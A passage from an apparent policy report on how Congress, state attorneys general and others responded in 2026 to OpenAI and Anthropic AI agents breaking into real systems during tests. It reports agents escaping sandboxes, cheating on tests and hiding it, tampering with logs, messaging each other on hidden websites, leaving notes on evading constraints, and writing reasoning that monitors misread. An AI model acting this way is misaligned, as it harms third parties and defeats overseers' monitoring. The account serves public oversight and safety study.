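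The letter drew almost no reaction outside the companies, and no advocacy group, Republican member, industry association or AI researcher seems to have published a statement for or against it. Some comments from the same weeks predate the letter and were about other things, though they could be mistaken for reactions to it. Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, told Reuters that AI's national security risks justified at least a basic set of rules, and Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, accused the administration of responding inadequately. PYMNTS had reported both remarks by 8 August.

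This silence is weak evidence about what people thought of the idea. Republicans had no need to argue against a hearing that no chair had proposed, and supporters of AI regulation already had several bills to campaign for.

### Johnson in September

Johnson's spokesman had not responded to MeriTalk's requests for comment. If Johnson replied to the members privately, neither side appears to have announced it.

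Johnson came closest to a public answer in two television interviews on Sunday 13 September. By then, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slowing the development of their models, and he had faced calls to cancel the House recess and pass a law. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports that he told CNN the companies were responsible for the safety of their own products and could halt their work whenever they liked. He also said that the companies did not agree on what the guardrails should be, and that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the developers to understand the details.

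Johnson also opposed any emergency moratorium because, he said, "China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). On NBC he moved a little closer to the critics, accepting that "some guardrails" were necessary and saying he would call members back for a vote "if we had a solution".

These arguments have some force against legislating in a hurry, but less against the 10 August request for hearings. The nineteen members had not asked for a moratorium, and if Congress knows less than the developers, that is a reason to question them. The companies' disagreement is another reason for a hearing, because members could compare their proposals.

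Johnson instead told both networks that he hoped to bring together Trump, members of Congress and the heads of the AI companies. The meeting took place at the White House on 29 September. That morning he told CNBC that he hoped any guardrails would be "voluntary" and that product liability law would keep the companies in check, according to *'I hope it's voluntary'* (Stan, 2026). Liability law can restrain companies to some extent, but usually only after someone has been harmed and gone to court.

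The executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day, a set of voluntary commitments that calls for strong internal controls and internal and external review. Johnson told reporters he had urged the meeting "for weeks", according to his office's transcript, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026). He called Trump "the only person on the planet who could have assembled this meeting", though a House committee could have invited the same people.

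Johnson explained why he was wary of relying on Congress. In February 2024 he had set up a bipartisan House task force on AI, which worked for almost a year and published its proposals that December. He said much of what Congress produced in that period was already obsolete. He promised that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel" and continue to deliberate. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) pointed out that he had not promised legislation.

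At the meeting, Johnson discussed AI safety with the heads of the biggest companies, which was part of what the signers wanted. But the executives were not under oath, and the meeting was no substitute for the open hearing the signers had requested. It's unclear whether Johnson meant it as a substitute. Neither Phifer's nor Stan's report of his September remarks mentions the letter, and at the end of that week Congress was due to leave Washington until after the midterm elections.

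## What did the letters to Altman and Amodei ask, and what did the companies answer?

Casar and Doris Matsui led two more letters on 10 August, one to Sam Altman at OpenAI and one to Dario Amodei at Anthropic. The letter to Altman has 23 numbered questions and 33 lettered sub-questions, and the letter to Amodei has 17 numbered questions and 28 lettered ones. The members asked both companies to publish their logs and to answer by 24 August.

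They also told both men that Congress must hold oversight hearings, fully investigate the incidents and each company's culpability, and put federal guardrails in place. They had asked Johnson only for the hearings.

### Thirty-one signers across three letters

Twenty-nine members signed the letter to Altman, and 22 of them also signed the one to Amodei. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) added the two totals and reported 51 signers, but only 29 different people signed. Everyone who signed the Speaker letter except Tlaib and Norton also signed both company letters. Matsui did not sign the Speaker letter.

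Seven Democrats signed only the letter to Altman: Nanette Diaz Barragán, Angie Craig, Chris Deluzio, Val Hoyle, Suhas Subramanyam, Paul Tonko and George Whitesides. They may have been particularly concerned about OpenAI, or that letter may have circulated for longer. Question 20 mentions reports that OpenAI would preview its most powerful model to the White House "as early as this week", and cites an Axios article from 26 July. Casar's staff therefore probably drafted that passage in the last week of July, when Anthropic had either just disclosed its incidents or not yet done so.

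The letter to Amodei looks adapted from the one to Altman. Question 13 refers to "this forthcoming model", but the letter mentions no such model elsewhere. The press release from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026), describes the members as demanding the information from OpenAI.

### What the members wanted to know

Most of the questions appear in both letters. The members first asked, for each incident, when the test started, when the models reached the internet, when the company found out and when it contacted the victims. They asked OpenAI whether it had noticed the break-in before or after Hugging Face did. They asked Anthropic whether it had learned of its own incidents only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search its records.

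The letters asked whether the companies were monitoring the tests and whether the models had disabled or evaded any controls. OpenAI was asked to respond to reports that it ran evaluations on a separate system without default monitoring, and that monitoring was disconnected in some earlier tests. Anthropic was asked whether it had checked Irregular's test environment and why Irregular had not detected anything.

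The members asked both companies whether anyone, inside or outside, had warned them of such an incident, and how they had responded. The answers would matter in any finding of negligence, because a company is harder to excuse if it ignored a warning.

The members also asked about the models that the companies use for their own work, such as writing code. They wanted to know how many times in the past year such a model had overstepped its limits, for example by leaving a sandbox, obtaining credentials it had not been issued or changing its own permissions. They also asked which company systems, if compromised, would let a model influence the training or safety testing of a future one. That question is important because nobody could rely on safety tests that an earlier model could tamper with.

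The lawmakers asked what rules each company had for reporting incidents to its leadership, the victims and governments, and whether it had followed them. They had to ask because no general federal rule required AI companies to report such incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) notes that European Union law already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to a regulator, the AI Office. It's unclear whether that law covers the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI says the main model involved was internal and never on the market.

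In Question 7 of both letters, the members reasonably asked what each company was doing to prevent a repeat. They also asked it to commit to guardrails that would "guarantee" there was none, and to say whether it would keep pursuing AI that can recursively improve itself before those guardrails existed. Such an AI would help to build more capable versions of itself, which could then do the same. Neither company was likely to accept these last two requests. No company could honestly guarantee that there would be no repeat, and promising to stop work on self-improving AI would have been a major change of strategy to announce in a letter to members of the minority party.

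Some of the hardest questions went only to OpenAI. Question 22 is about its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for judging how dangerous a model is and which safeguards it needs. According to the members, OpenAI admitted in February 2026 that it lacked robust tests for long-range autonomy, the ability of a model to work alone for long periods. That month it released a model that it considered high-risk for hacking, but it left out safeguards against misalignment that the framework prescribes because, it said, the model lacked long-range autonomy.

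If the members' account is right, OpenAI skipped a safeguard because a model lacked an ability that OpenAI admitted it couldn't measure well. The Hugging Face incident then showed OpenAI's agents working by themselves for days. The members asked what the company was doing to comply with its own rules.

Question 15 concerned a Reuters report that an agent had left notes on how other agents could free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints. The members asked OpenAI to describe every such case and how it had responded.

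### Can a model's written reasoning show what it believed?

Question 16 to Anthropic is the most probing in either letter. It challenges the company's July claim, based mainly on Claude's written reasoning, that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. Models like Claude write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers read it to find out why a model did something.

The members objected that Anthropic's own research had cast doubt on such evidence. They cited a paper by the company, "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think", which found that written reasoning often omits the factors that actually drive a model's behaviour. They asked whether Anthropic had tested Claude's stated belief in any other way, and suggested several:

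- looking at the model's internal activity instead of its words
- using classifiers that detect whether a model thinks it is in a test
- rerunning the episode with something changed, to see whether the model acts differently

If Anthropic had done none of this, they asked what made the transcripts strong enough to support its conclusion.

If Claude attacked real companies only because of an honest mistake about where it was, better-sealed test environments would largely solve the problem. But if the goal of finishing the task biased its reasoning about where it was, it might do the same outside a test. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar objection to Anthropic's July account and calls for "better thinking around model beliefs when models engage in motivated reasoning".

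The experiments Anthropic published on 9 September largely supported the members' suspicion. Besides rerunning the episodes with edited evidence, Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity and found weak signs that the model's statements were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state indicated. The model was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

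Anthropic then tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated. This reliance on written reasoning was the same weakness that the members had identified in Anthropic's explanation.

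### The first replies

Anthropic replied on 24 August, the deadline, and OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. The Next Web, citing Casar's office, dates OpenAI's reply to 2 September. Casar's office released his response that day, and his response dates OpenAI's letter to 31 August.

According to Casar's response, Anthropic's letter confirmed how late the company had noticed the incidents and described how Mythos 5 had raised doubts in its reasoning and then dismissed them. Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the behaviour in all three cases.

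A week later Anthropic published a much fuller account, which answers some of the members' questions though it wasn't addressed to them. One question was whether the company had checked Irregular's environment. Anthropic conceded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of that environment. It now wants its partners to verify the configuration before every test. It had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some higher-risk training. It had also built a classifier that can block a model's escape attempt before it runs, end the task and alert a person.

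In the same account, Anthropic partly answers the question about models overstepping their limits. It reviewed recent internal evaluations run in its own sandbox tools and found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside systems. It did find faulty configurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. The review covered only evaluations, but the members had also asked about training and the everyday use of Claude inside the company.

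OpenAI relied more on documents already public. In its letter, the company cited a 6 August talk at the Black Hat security conference, its own 26 August account, the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, and reports by Hugging Face and JFrog, the maker of Artifactory. OpenAI's account included a 38-page technical report prepared with help from the security firm CrowdStrike, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026).

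Those documents answered many of the questions about the timeline, but OpenAI had promised the report before Casar and Matsui wrote. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson saying on 24 July that OpenAI would publish a technical report once its review was complete. The report came out two days after the members' deadline, so OpenAI may have delayed its letter until it could cite the report.

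In the letter, OpenAI also said its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) from Reuters, which reviewed the letter. OpenAI said it would monitor its systems' actions more closely, including the tools they use and the steps they follow, and that it had made the internet harder to reach during safety tests.

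Until the automated version is ready, people decide whether to stop a model. According to The Next Web, an automated alert calls in researchers and security engineers, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule is sensible because staff must now pause if they are unsure. But it might not have helped on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff traced the suspicious activity to a known test and decided there was no need to stop it, because they could have made the same mistake within 30 minutes.

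### Casar's follow-ups

Casar wrote back to both companies on 2 September, this time without Matsui or the other signers. He gave each until 15 September to answer the August questions in full.

Casar was right that both companies had left a lot out. He complained that OpenAI had not said how often its models had reached the internet without permission during training or tests. In a footnote to its letter, OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe or count them. It neither confirmed nor denied the reports of disconnected monitoring. It also did not explain how it had classified the models under the Preparedness Framework, whether it had told any government agency about the incident, or what had happened to the credentials and data that its agents took.

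In his letter to Amodei, Casar wrote that Anthropic had failed to fully answer a majority of the questions. By a rough count, the letter's complaints concern nine of the 17. The omission that mattered most to him was a count of how often models used inside the company had overstepped their limits. Anthropic also had not explained which models, dates and kinds of test its search of 141,006 runs covered, or said whether anyone had warned it of the risk.

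His list for OpenAI also draws on nine questions, but out of 23, and he did not present it as complete. His own evidence suggests that OpenAI had answered a larger share of its questions than Anthropic had, though OpenAI could cite its technical report, while Anthropic was still investigating.

Casar also asked Anthropic new questions, prompted by what OpenAI had published. He asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. He wrote that he was repeating question 4, but that question had asked about warnings of a risk, while the new, more specific version asks about signs of an attack in progress.

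He also asked whether Anthropic would delay training runs or new models until METR finished its review, as OpenAI had delayed its largest planned run while it checked its safeguards. Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced that it had resumed most of its paused training and its outside hacking tests, which suggests that it did not intend to wait.

### The dispute over the logs

Casar's first complaint to both companies was that they had not released the logs, which outsiders would need to check Anthropic's claim about its product safeguards. He told OpenAI that "six days of supervised access" for investigators it had chosen was no substitute for publishing them.

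OpenAI could reply that it had let those investigators read the agents' unedited reasoning, and that they had published critical findings. But OpenAI had also chosen which weeks they could examine. Senator Blumenthal's letter to Altman (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had allowed data on only one week. The permitted period was longer, although nearly all the transcripts the investigators read came from its last week.

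Neither company seems to have said publicly why it is withholding its logs, but there are plausible reasons. A full record of a break-in could contain working attack methods, details of the victims' systems, and the reasoning of unreleased models, which competitors would like to study. It could also reveal the solutions to a test, making the test less useful in the future.

The members asked for the logs to be released publicly, which made it easier for the companies to refuse. An offer to receive the logs in confidence would have met most of these objections, but the members did not make one. They also did not define "the relevant logs", which for OpenAI could mean a list of commands or the complete transcripts of about 700 agents. Casar's group, unlike a committee with a subpoena, could not compel the companies to hand over the material.

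On 9 September, Anthropic published the transcript of a Mythos 5 run, one of the seven runs now known to have broken into real systems. This run was a good choice because Anthropic considers the model's behaviour in it the most worrying, and question 16 applies to it most directly. Its publication also shows that a company can release at least some of these records. The transcripts of the other six runs do not appear to have been published, and OpenAI appears to have released no logs beyond the excerpts in the investigators' report.

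### After the September deadline

Neither company seems to have sent Casar a second reply by 15 September, or to have announced one since. But Anthropic's 9 September assessment answered several of his complaints. For example, it explained how Claude had "tried and failed" to get real money, which Casar had asked about in question 15. The model, Mythos 5, needed a phone number to register an email address. To pay for the number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service.

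The assessment also disclosed the fourth incident, from January, which answered Casar's question about whether the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic wrote that it found the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. It gave no exact date, so it's unclear whether it knew of the fourth incident when it replied to the members on 24 August. Casar still referred to three incidents on 2 September.

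The table shows where the main questions stood in early December, going by what the companies had made public.

| Asked | Answered | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| When did each incident happen, and when did the company notice? | Mostly, by both | A complete timeline from Anthropic |
| Had anyone warned the company? | By neither | What warnings there were, and what the companies did about them |
| Did the company monitor the tests? | Partly, by both | The reported cases of disconnected monitoring at OpenAI |
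| How often did models used inside the company overstep their limits in the past year? | Partly by Anthropic, for evaluations | A full count from either company |
| Did the company tell the authorities? | Not by OpenAI, which named no agency | Anthropic's rules for reporting incidents, and whether OpenAI told any agency |
| Is written reasoning enough to show what Claude believed? | By Anthropic, which conceded that it is not | An equally thorough study of the January incident |
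| Will the company stop pursuing self-improving AI until it has guardrails? | By neither | The whole question |
| Will the company publish its logs? | By Anthropic, for one run | Six Anthropic runs and all of OpenAI's |

On self-improving AI, Anthropic has since let METR, an outside group, examine how much its models speed up its own research, but it has made little of the evidence public. METR reported in November that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that in the week of Casar's follow-ups, he and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence.

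OpenAI's omission of an incident count soon looked more serious. On 4 September, two days after Casar's complaint, Reuters reported on the German website where OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages in May. Irwin quotes Reuters as saying that OpenAI officials had known "weeks ago but kept it under wraps". If so, the company already knew about the German case when it wrote to the members on 31 August, in a letter that referred to its earlier activities only in a footnote. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that Reuters later found the agents had used more than ten other undisclosed websites to communicate.

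Anthropic has also disclosed more incidents. Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops* describes a series of them, many involving government websites. In one, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. These disclosures do not provide the yearly count that the members requested.

OpenAI's silence about earlier warnings came up again on 29 October, when Casar and nineteen other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the firing of three safety researchers. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the letter cites a New York Times account of two employees who had warned executives months before the Hugging Face incident. According to that account, the employees said OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives replied that the tests had to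 move fast so that the models could ship on time.

The members complained that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned these warnings, although question 6 had asked for that information. Casar had left question 6 off his September list of what OpenAI had failed to answer, so he may not have known then how much relevant information the company had.

The same day, OpenAI published a partial answer to question 5, which asked when the company could have stopped the attack. Constantin reports that OpenAI ran its new monitors on a replay of the incident and that they flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead.

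## What other inquiries followed, and has a hearing been held?

One congressional hearing on the break-ins is known to have taken place by early December 2026. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held it in a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. It wasn't the hearing the House Democrats had asked for. The five witnesses named in press reports were all outside experts, and Hawley said Sam Altman had declined an invitation.

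No House committee appears to have held a hearing on the incidents in those months. The press could have missed a minor session, but would hardly have missed an appearance by Altman or Dario Amodei.

### What others had done by 10 August

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran called their shutdown bill the AI Kill Switch Act. According to a news report on Lieu's office website, the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", when a model does something risky that its developer did not intend. The department could then order the company to shut down a model that endangered human life or the economy. The AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, which favour some AI safety rules, supported the bill.

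This power would not have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended, so no official could have ordered the right company to act in time. Moran had introduced another bill in June to create a federal framework for reporting such incidents. That bill addresses a more basic problem, although companies can report only the incidents they notice.

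Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez dated their request to OpenAI 31 July and announced it on 3 August. In the letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they expressed concern that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". They also raised the problem, not mentioned in the Speaker letter, that the guardrails that stop criminals from misusing a model can also stop a company's defenders from using it to investigate an attack.

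The two members asked for a briefing as soon as possible but set no date and threatened no consequences. Neither they nor OpenAI seems to have said whether it took place. Such briefings are usually private, so we can't infer much from the lack of a public statement.

### The states

The attorneys general of fifteen states, all Republicans, wrote to Altman on 3 August. They had more legal power than any individual member of Congress, because they enforce state laws on consumer protection and data privacy and can take a company to court. Their letter, from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), makes three demands:

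- OpenAI should preserve eleven categories of material, including records of earlier intrusions and any complaints about inadequate safeguards.
- It should protect employees who report wrongdoing.
- It should immediately stop tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced hacking, until it can show that it controls them.

The first demand, that OpenAI preserve the material, was probably the most useful. The attorneys general warned that OpenAI could face court sanctions if it failed to do so and they later sued, though the demand did not require OpenAI to show the material to anyone. Casar and Matsui asked for some of the same records a week later but could not threaten sanctions.

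The third request was the most drastic that any group of officials had made of OpenAI by then. It would have removed the immediate danger, but OpenAI could no longer have measured how well its next model could hack, and would have had to choose safeguards without knowing what they needed to prevent.

One of the fifteen, Alabama attorney general Steve Marshall, went further and opened an investigation on 24 August into whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). He called the incident an "AI lab leak". OpenAI replied that it was conducting a thorough review and would share its technical report with the relevant authorities.

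Consumer protection law may not suit the case well, since the known victims were other businesses and the main model was a prototype that OpenAI had never sold. Marshall would presumably have to argue that OpenAI misled its customers about safety or treated them unfairly. He does not appear to have announced a result.

A larger group of 42 attorneys general opened a broader investigation, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

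A private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September, alleging that the company had violated the state's computer-access law. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". If the court lets the suit proceed, the group could demand documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath, which Casar's group could not do.

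### Senators' demands in September

Bernie Sanders followed his letter of 10 August with the superintelligence bill that he and Casar announced in September. According to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and Casar would sponsor the House version. Within a month of asking for hearings without endorsing any bill, Casar was sponsoring one of the most restrictive AI proposals in Congress.

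Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI; Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident for METR. They had an hour, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

Richard Blumenthal wanted answers to seven questions by 24 September. He asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped and acted without authorisation, and quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while". He also asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises its board, had learned of the breaches, and whether the board had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

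Blumenthal also asked why OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, only weeks after agents had been caught evading safeguards. OpenAI had disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" than earlier ones. Reduced monitorability matters for any future inquiry because investigators had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to reconstruct the July attack.

On 10 September, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they need to assess OpenAI's models.

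Hawley announced his investigation the same day. As a subcommittee chair from the majority party, he could hold a hearing, which no Democrat in either chamber could do. He sent Altman 16 questions and requested a wide range of documents by 1 October (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not acted more drastically once its researchers knew that agents were misbehaving, and complained that the company had redacted important details from its technical report.

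Hawley also argued that OpenAI had given the outside investigators too little material, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). Much of this matches what Casar had written a week earlier, but Hawley was also responding to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had publicly resigned the week of Hawley's inquiry and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hawley asked what would happen if agents broke into banks, utilities or other infrastructure, and who would be liable.

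OpenAI told reporters much the same thing it had told the House members, that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. The Next Web noted that the sixteen questions came with a deadline but were not a subpoena. Neither Hawley nor OpenAI seems to have published any answers.

The table shows the main official responses, including the Speaker letter. Several of these officials may have received private answers.

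| Date | Action | Power behind it | Known result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | Lieu and Moran propose the AI Kill Switch Act | None unless it becomes law | No sign of passage |
| 31 July | Ogles and Ramirez ask OpenAI for a briefing | A request from a subcommittee's leaders, without a subpoena | None announced |
| 3 August | Fifteen attorneys general write to OpenAI | Can investigate and sue under state law | Alabama opened an investigation |
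| 10 August | Nineteen House Democrats write to Johnson | None | No public reply |
| 10 August | Sanders asks three companies to pause | None | He announced a bill in September |
| 24 August | Alabama investigates OpenAI | State consumer protection law | None announced |
| 9 September | Blumenthal sends OpenAI seven questions | None | No published answers |
| 10 September | Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | Can call a hearing | Hearing on 30 September |

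Nearly all the actions aimed at a particular company concerned OpenAI, probably because the Hugging Face incident was the largest and best documented, so Casar's letters to Anthropic were among the few official attempts to question that company about its incidents.

### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley's subcommittee deals with disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. It belongs to the Senate committee for homeland security, which makes it a slightly less odd place for the subject. He titled the hearing "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" and heard from:

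- Chris Painter, the president of METR
- Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models deceive people
- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group
- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University
- Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a firm that protects industrial control systems

Painter presented METR's findings on the Hugging Face incident. He told senators that the break-in was "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal", which was to cheat on the tests and hide the cheating. The agents spent days working to hide it and tried to interfere with logs. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many other incidents might never become public.

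One witness, Kokotajlo, wanted Congress to require companies to disclose incident logs to third parties, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. If the third parties kept the logs confidential, this could avoid some of the objections to Casar's demand for full publication. Another witness, Hobbhahn, recommended "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers would test models throughout development with the same access as employees.

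Hobbhahn also warned that logs may become less informative. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in a form people could not clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." The previous year, researchers studying an OpenAI model had found that some of its reasoning was not in English and that they couldn't fully understand it. He said one could train other models to translate it but considered that a brittle solution.

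Gaudette gave an example closer to the signers' fears for hospitals and banks, though it involved a person deliberately using AI to attack. The AI system had directed the attacker toward the network that controlled a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and then rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said many small and midsize American utilities lacked the staff and money to watch their networks properly.

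Much of the discussion was about who should pay for the damage. Hawley's view was that "if you break it, you pay for it". Ohm said victims might already be able to sue under state negligence and product-liability law, but he expected years of confusing cases. Criminal law is harder to apply because it usually requires proof of human intent.

Ohm therefore suggested strict liability when an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm even if it was careful, so a court would not need to decide whether the company had been negligent, which is one of the questions in the Speaker letter. His proposal would not cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face unless the law counted that company's servers as critical infrastructure. He also suggested changing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that people harmed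 by an AI agent's attack could sue the agent's developer.

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced plans for an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents hack others. Bruce Schneier had asked why nobody was charging OpenAI, and the act could provide grounds for such charges in future cases.

Senators disagreed about whether strict rules would help China, though not along party lines. Liu reports that Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, both worried that China would not slow down if the United States did. Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would allow rogue agents to operate freely in its economy.

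The hearing met part of the Speaker letter's request, since it was public and independent experts testified. But the signers had wanted to question chief executives, and no witness could speak for the companies. Painter's colleagues had not investigated how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings, so he was poorly placed to explain why the company had resumed testing in July.

Altman had been more willing to meet politicians in private. On 29 July he was in Washington to see senators, and Rozen (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models with US senators* that he planned to discuss OpenAI's upcoming models. There is no report that Hawley invited Amodei, whose company was not a target of the inquiry.

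Altman refused a Republican chair's invitation to testify, which suggests that the House would have needed a subpoena, or a believable threat of one. An invitation from a full committee to several chief executives might have been harder to refuse than one from a subcommittee to Altman alone. Hawley does not seem to have sought a subpoena.

### Had Congress "completely failed to respond"?

Congress was looking into AI and hacking before anyone knew about the break-ins. On 4 June, Ogles chaired a hearing of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection and put four witnesses under oath. The transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists them as a vice president of Google's threat intelligence group, the head of a firm that secures AI-written code, an analyst from the Electronic Frontier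 Foundation, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sent its own witness, although both belong to Meserole's industry-supported group. Ogles said the Homeland Security Committee had also held roundtables, hearings and briefings with the leading AI labs over the previous months. His opening statement focused on attackers who might use AI and the spread of Chinese models, but he also described AI agents as a new "attack surface", meaning another way into a network.

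By that date, Claude had already broken into real organisations and OpenAI's agents had reached the internet. Members could not ask about either, because Anthropic had not noticed the break-ins and OpenAI had not disclosed its agents' access. Hearings are limited in this respect, since even a witness under oath can't reveal an incident that the company has missed.

In the last week of July, before the letter to Speaker Johnson, Senator Maria Cantwell raised the Hugging Face incident at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on a broader subject. A transcript of her remarks (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) shows her discussing it with Asad Ramzanali, an AI policy expert at Vanderbilt University who had mentioned it in his testimony. The hearing came within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure, but neither chamber had held a hearing devoted to the incident.

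The phrase "completely failed to respond" was too strong as of 10 August, given the briefing request, the Kill Switch bill and Cantwell's questions. Saying that Congress had failed to act would have been accurate and almost as damaging.

By December, the charge was harder to defend against the Senate, where Hawley had opened an inquiry and held a hearing, than against the House, the chamber the signers could hope to influence. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, who had signed the letter to Altman, had pushed for a September committee session to amend and vote on the FRONTIER Act, a major AI bill. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that he wanted to add rules on keeping models contained. No bill written in response to the incidents appears to have become law by early December.

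### The White House's alternative

The Trump administration relied on the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies had signed the day before Hawley's hearing, and later set dates for carrying it out. On 3 December it said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

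An outside auditor could be useful. For instance, one might have insisted that Anthropic itself check Irregular's test environment. Auditors can also work continuously, while a hearing lasts a few hours.

The accord's weakness is that companies will choose and pay their own auditors, and the commitments remain voluntary. The standards are also due a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors, who may have to start without them. The accord covers future controls and gives the public no account of what managers at OpenAI and Anthropic knew before July, which was a large part of what the letter's signers wanted to find out.

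Hawley was suspicious of the companies' willingness to cooperate. At his hearing he criticised them for seeking a national AI law that would exempt them from antitrust law, which stops competitors from colluding. Such an exemption could let rivals agree to slow down together. He said the companies welcomed regulation "except that they want to write all the regulations".

### What the elections changed

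Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. By early the next morning, projections in ABC News' *Democrats take the House. Here’s what they plan to investigate* (2026) showed them with at least 53 of the 100 Senate seats. When they take control on 3 January 2027, they will gain the committee chairs and subpoena power that the letter's signers lacked.

Trump remains president and can veto bills, so NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) predicts much more oversight than major legislation. The election therefore helps the Speaker letter's request for hearings more than it helps Casar's tax on AI companies or Sanders's pause, because a hearing doesn't need the president's signature.

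Hearings take time, and Democrats have other subjects to investigate. Democratic staff told NPR that their likely priorities included the Epstein files, corruption in the administration and the conduct of immigration agents. Robert Garcia of California, who is expected to chair the House Oversight Committee, had told people to "LAWYER UP" if he wants to investigate them.

Democrats have also promised to investigate the AI industry, but their most recent promises are about computer chips. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks lawmakers' statements about technology investigations. As of 24 November, its latest entries concerned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, whose board had just reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. Lawmakers wanted to know whether Nvidia had complied with US export controls and what part the administration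 had played in Huang's return.

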